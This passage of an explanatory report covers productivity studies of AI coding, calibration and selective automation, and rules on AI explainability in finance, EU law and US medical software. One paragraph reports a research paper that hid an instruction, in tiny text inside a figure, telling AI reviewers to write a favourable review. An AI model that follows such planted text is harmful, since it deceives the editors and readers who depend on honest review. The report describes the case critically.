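Output per developer doubled. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI raised it by a factor of about 1.5, and they can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and it fell slightly across the company. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days.

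He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If weaker review had let many more obvious defects through, reversals should have risen. But a reversal requires someone to notice the defect, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. The share of changes reversed therefore depends on how many are bad and on how many of the bad ones developers catch and undo. It is 2% if 4% of changes are bad and developers reverse half of them, and also 2% if 6% are bad and they reverse a third.

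This possibility is hard to dismiss at a company where people were looking at less of the code. Silent defects like those participants missed in the laboratory study of coding agents might never lead to a reversal. He and colleagues say their measures don't capture defects, incidents or hard-to-maintain code. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, while all changes grew by a factor of 1.8. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

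The company had partly replaced human reviewers with AI ones, which can catch defects that tests miss. But unlike Lean's kernel, an AI reviewer gives an opinion, and the text under review can sway that opinion. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a research paper with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to write a favourable review, placed in a figure in tiny letters the same colour as the graph.

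### Confidence and selective automation

When nobody can test an answer directly, the model's stated confidence may show which answers deserve a closer look. Suppose three loan models assess the same 100 applications and each gets 75 right. They are right equally often on each half of the applications and differ only in their stated confidence.

| | First 50 applications (45 right) | Other 50 applications (30 right) |
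|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% confident | 60% confident |
| Model B | 75% confident | 75% confident |
| Model C | 99% confident | 90% confident |

Model A is calibrated, since 45 of 50 is 90% and 30 of 50 is 60%. Model B is also calibrated, because 75% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help the officer decide which applications to check. Model C is badly overconfident, but it is more confident in the group where it is right more often, so it separates the two groups as well as Model A does. However, a bank that took Model C's figures literally would expect about 94 or 95 right answers and get 75.

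Even perfect calibration doesn't show that a particular answer is right. Five of Model A's 50 most confident answers are wrong, and the figures don't show which ones. To check calibration, the bank has to compare the model's stated probabilities with what happened in many past cases, and repeat the comparison as its customers change.

Selective automation uses the model's confidence to determine whether the model or a person makes each decision. If the probabilities of the model's two most probable answers differ by more than a set threshold, the system accepts the model's answer. Otherwise, a person decides. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the system would accept an answer with a probability of 45% if the runner-up had 20%, but would leave the decision to a person if the probabilities were 30% and 25%.

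With Model A, the bank could accept the 50 confident answers automatically and leave the other 50 applications to the officer. This would be more accurate than using the model alone only if she got more than 30 of them right. If she got 35 right, overall accuracy would be 80%. But the model did poorly on these applications, and she may too.

#### A benchmark from the visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues estimated how selective automation would have affected the results of the 20 students who saw the model's probabilities in their visual-puzzle experiment. They set the threshold at 10 percentage points before looking at the students' results, then substituted the model's answer for the student's wherever the gap was large enough.

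| | Students' own decisions | With selective automation |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (*g*) | 75.8% | 95.0% |
| Errors recovered (*r*) | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy | 60.5% | 69.5% |

The percentages correspond to 200 decisions. The rule restored 23 right model answers that students had rejected and overrode five of their corrections to wrong ones, for a net gain of 18 right answers. All of the benefit came from reducing underreliance. A rule that only replaces people's answers with the model's can't raise *r*, because it never corrects a model error that a person missed.

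Results in real use could be better or worse. The students worked through every puzzle. People who saw only the uncertain ones might concentrate better, or might lose the practice that easier puzzles gave the students. The model gets 87.9% of the full test set right, compared with 60% of the puzzles in this experiment, so the same threshold might let through a different share of its errors. Its probabilities weren't calibrated, so the 10-point gap had no fixed meaning, but answers with larger gaps could still be right more often, as with Model C.

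The rule would be much worse at catching errors on the law-test questions, where ChatGPT-5 frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. If nearly every answer passed the threshold, accuracy would be close to the model's 60% and *r* would be close to zero. That accuracy would still be higher than the 47% students achieved when they saw the probabilities, but lower than the 72.5% they achieved with ChatGPT-5's written explanations. Part of the problem may be how the researchers got the probabilities. For the puzzles, they computed them from the network's output scores, but for the law questions they asked ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each option.

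### Tasks with no cheap check

Many of the questions people most want help with have no answer that anyone can check before acting. The outcome of a forecast, for example, is usually known too late to help with the decision, and a single outcome shows little about whether the forecast was good. If the loan model gives an applicant a 20% chance of default and she defaults, the model may still have been right about the risk. To check the estimate, the bank would have to follow many such applicants. Even if the estimate is right, chance could easily produce anything from 12 to 28 defaults among 100 of them.

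A diagnosis usually has a right answer, but a clinic may never learn it. Suppose a model classifies a mole as harmless and the patient never comes back. If the mole was a melanoma, another hospital may find it years later, while the clinic's records still show no mistake. The clinic could re-examine a random sample of such patients to estimate how often the model misses a melanoma, but this would help only the patients in the sample.

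Policy advice is even harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened under a different policy. If a government follows a model's advice to cut a tax and employment rises, it might have risen anyway. The advice may also depend on how much a higher deficit matters compared with more jobs, which nobody can settle with later figures.

People can still check parts of such answers. An official can look up the sources in a policy memo and recalculate its figures, just as the loan officer can compare an applicant's stated debts with the file. The official could also ask the model to predict what will happen to employment, and by when, if the government cuts the tax. If the prediction turned out to be wrong, she would have reason to doubt the model's next recommendation, but the tax cut would already be law.

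## What do regulators require, and when do they accept less explanation?

The law may give someone a right to an explanation even when nobody can test a model's answer in advance. If a bank uses a model to help decide on loans, an applicant who is refused wants to know why. The loan officer needs enough information to overrule the model when it is wrong, and the public authority that supervises the bank wants evidence that the bank understands the model. Different rules cover each of these needs, and only some allow something else to make up for a weak explanation.

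### What financial supervisors expect

Supervisors worry about black-box models because a bank that misjudges its risks can fail. When the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first planned to let banks use their own models to calculate their capital needs, it warned against black boxes that bank staff did not understand well.

Most national guidelines on managing models don't mention explainability, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues show that many of the guidelines' provisions imply it. For example, senior managers have to understand the models well enough to challenge them, and independent reviewers have to judge whether the method is sound. Because the guidelines apply stricter checks to riskier models and count complexity as a risk, they require more explanation for complex models, which are harder to explain.

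Explanation requirements are harder to meet for models bought from outside companies. In a 2024 UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it relied on other companies' models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats such a model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that a firm may have to assess the model with the best information available.

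#### A proposal to accept less explanation

CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, observes that applying such rules strictly would in effect ban the most advanced models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a way around this in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a Basel body that supports financial supervisors. Their proposal is not a rule, and they present it as their own view, not the institute's.

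Under the proposal, a bank could use a complex model that falls short of explainability standards if it met four conditions:

- The model performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler, more traditional ones.
- It falls short of the standards by only a limited amount.
- The decision to allow it takes account of how risky its use is.
- The bank adds enough safeguards.

To meet the first condition, the bank would compare the complex model with simpler ones in a range of scenarios, including some with very different inputs. Suppose it tests two models on 1,000 past loans and they disagree about 50 of them. If the complex model is right about 30 of those and the simple one about 20, the complex model is one percentage point more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. With 10,000 loans and a split of 300 to 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the gap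 would still be one point, and the proposal doesn't say whether that is enough. Past loans also wouldn't show which model is better for the kinds of applicants the bank used to refuse.

The second condition is even harder to apply, because without an agreed measure of faithfulness a bank can't show how far its model falls short. CDBF advises caution about this part of the proposal.

The paper describes the safeguards in general terms. The table illustrates how some of them might work for a loan model and what each could miss.

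| Safeguard | Possible use | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stability testing, including by outsiders | Submit the same application several times, then with tiny changes, and compare the results | A model that is consistently wrong |
| Monitoring of outputs | Track refusals and defaults every week | Good applicants whom the bank refuses |
| Human oversight | Have an officer review each recommendation | Errors that the officer accepts |
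| Circuit breaker (an automatic halt) | Stop the model if refusals double in a day | A slow decline |
| Stricter control of data | Trace each income figure to its source | A bad rule learned from accurate data |

For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, supervisors could also require the bank to be ready to stop using the model quickly. This works only if the bank has a replacement, which could be a simpler model kept for comparison, as long as it is up to date.

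Even if supervisors adopted the proposal, banks might not use the models it allows. In interviews by Evite and colleagues, finance professionals required any AI system to be accurate and legally compliant, but how easy it was to understand affected whether people trusted it, used it and could defend its decisions.

#### Limits on models that set capital

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate a bank's required capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. A bank needs less capital if its model rates its loans as safer, so it gains from a model that underestimates risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk and lending, or setting a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can lower its required capital.

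An output floor limits how far the model's estimate can fall below the result of a standard calculation that regulators prescribe:

**risk that counts = the larger of (model's estimate) and (floor × standard result)**

Suppose the standard method gives a bank £800 million of risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets adjusted for risk, and its own model gives £400 million. The international Basel III standard sets the floor at 72.5% of the first figure, so the bank must count at least £580 million. With a capital requirement of 8%, it must hold £46.4 million, instead of £32 million under its own model. A stricter floor of 90% would raise the requirement to £57.6 million.

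A floor limits the harm from an underestimate of risk, even if nobody knows why the model made it. But it reduces a bank's gain from a model that correctly estimates a risk below the floor, and it doesn't help an applicant whom a model wrongly rejects.

#### Insurers and US banks

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published guidance in July 2025 that takes a similar approach. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, supervisors should require insurers to explain their AI systems' results meaningfully, especially when the results affect customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional calculations. It could also use a complex model with SHAP or LIME, while recognising the limits of those methods.

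The guidance suggests considering a simpler model if the risks are high or the explanation methods are weak. If a highly complex model can't reach the desired level of explainability, the insurer should consider and document other protections, such as better data management and human oversight. If a system is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, it should fail safely or pass the case to a person. The guidance also says insurers should tailor explanations to the audience.

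US bank regulators have moved towards fewer fixed requirements. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 handbook that, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, had called for judging whether a hard-to-assess model was explainable enough for its use.

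The new guidance still covers testing, monitoring and whether a model's design is sound. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to the consultancy KPMG, supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

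The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It can therefore cover a neural network that scores loan applications, but not a language model that writes the officer's explanation. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

### What a refused applicant can find out

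A bank has duties to the people it refuses credit as well as to its supervisor. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives those people a right to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must give the main reasons, and they must accurately describe factors that it actually considered. Saying only that an applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

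With a points score, a lender can find these reasons by comparing the applicant's points with those of people who only just passed. If she got 15 points for payment history where they averaged 40, and 30 for income where they averaged 35, payment history is the main reason. A neural network has no such list of points, so the lender may have to use a post hoc method such as SHAP. The notice will be wrong if that method misidentifies the reasons.

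The US rule in effect requires explanations to be faithful. In the earlier example of a model that relied on an applicant's postcode, a notice that gave her debts as the reason would break the rule, however high her debts were. But she can learn very little from a faithful notice, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A reason such as "length of employment" may be enough.

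#### The Court of Justice ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

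The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from the customer's personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does.

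A company can't refuse to explain just because its method is a trade secret. A company that claims the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides what to disclose.

This right concerns decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right may therefore apply even when a bank officer makes the final decision, if the bank's officers nearly always follow the score.

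#### The right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. The Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

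She can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. In the loan example, the bank would have to explain how the officer used the model's recommendation and what the decision was based on. The text doesn't explicitly require an account of how the model calculated its output.

BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. According to an article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the Article 86 right to an explanation will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't give the same right, so it may matter most when a person uses AI but makes the decision themselves, which the GDPR right may not cover.

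### What the person using the model must know

Under the AI Act text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must also be transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer (the provider) must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it less accurate. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't limit high-risk uses to interpretable models.

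The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
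- stop the system safely.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in its drafting history to explain why it names only automation bias. They object mainly that the duty falls on the provider, which they consider the wrong party, or at least only one of the right ones. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the bank decides how many applications an officer must clear each day, how it trains her and whether it holds her responsible for mistakes. The Act does separately require deployers, such as the bank, to choose competent overseers.

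Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification, when the law should require measures that reduce the bias. A provider that wants to show it has complied might also add so many warnings that officers start to reject good recommendations.

A regulator would struggle to prove automation bias in a particular case. If an officer accepts a refusal, the regulator may not know whether the refusal was right, and a single acceptance wouldn't show a tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on automation bias and how people work with AI.

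A related duty has become weaker. The Act used to require organisations to do what they could to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

#### When the European duties apply

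That change came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the wording of the articles on transparency and human oversight alone. But the amendments delay both, because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them weren't ready. The official text on EUR-Lex gives these dates:

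| Systems | Transparency and oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a provider puts a credit model on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to its operators only if the model's design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore use an older model for years without having to meet these rules, though how long may depend on which updates count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

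The start date for the right to an explanation is less clear. The right is in a different chapter from the delayed duties, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems could also limit the right. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would have a stronger case under the GDPR, if the decision was automated.

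### Software that advises doctors

Under US law, medical software that explains its recommendations may need less testing. Since 2016, some software that makes recommendations to doctors has not counted as a medical device, so its developer doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.

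The FDA can regulate software that fails these conditions as a device and require evidence that it is safe and effective. An AI that reads mammograms is a device even if it explains its results well. Developers of other software may be able to choose between showing doctors the basis for its recommendations and going through FDA review, where the FDA accepts less explanation in return for more evidence.

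The FDA revised its guidance on this in January 2026. The guidance advises developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it did in testing, so that doctors can review its recommendations. Doctors also need the relevant facts about the patient. If the software recommends a drug because of a kidney test and a published guideline, a doctor can look up both and decide for herself. She doesn't need to know everything the model calculated, so this condition has more to do with whether she can check the recommendation than with how faithfully the explanation describes the model's calculations.

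The 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation, partly because a single answer might encourage automation bias. Under the 2026 version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But a doctor who sees only one option has to notice for herself when another would be better.

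### Can a reviewer make up for a weak explanation?

The rules are strictest about what affected people must be told. Supervisors and users can more often accept something else instead.

| Rule or proposal | Who gets the information | What can make up for a weak explanation |
|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | Refused applicant | Nothing |
| GDPR, as applied in C-203/22 | Person subject to an automated decision | Nothing, though an authority or court may limit disclosure to protect secrets |
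| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by the decision | Nothing, unless other law makes an exception |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployer and its overseers | Information on accuracy and limits, with human oversight |
| Insurance supervisors' guidance | Supervisors, auditors and customers | Data controls and human oversight |
| Financial Stability Institute proposal | Bank and its supervisor | Much better performance, with safeguards |
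| FDA rules on advice software | Doctor | FDA review of the software as a device |

Several of these rules assume that a person can catch errors that an explanation doesn't reveal. The experiments described earlier support this only under certain conditions. Factory workers who could compare a circuit board with a picture of a faultless one caught most of the AI's mistakes even without a heatmap. But doctors and medical students accepted many wrong answers from a failing AI, and training in evaluating AI output didn't reliably protect doctors from its errors. A loan officer has no faultless example to compare with a prediction of default, so her review is a weak substitute for an explanation. Before accepting officers' oversight as a safeguard, a supervisor could ask the bank to measure how many planted errors they catch, but none of the rules in the table expressly requires such a test.
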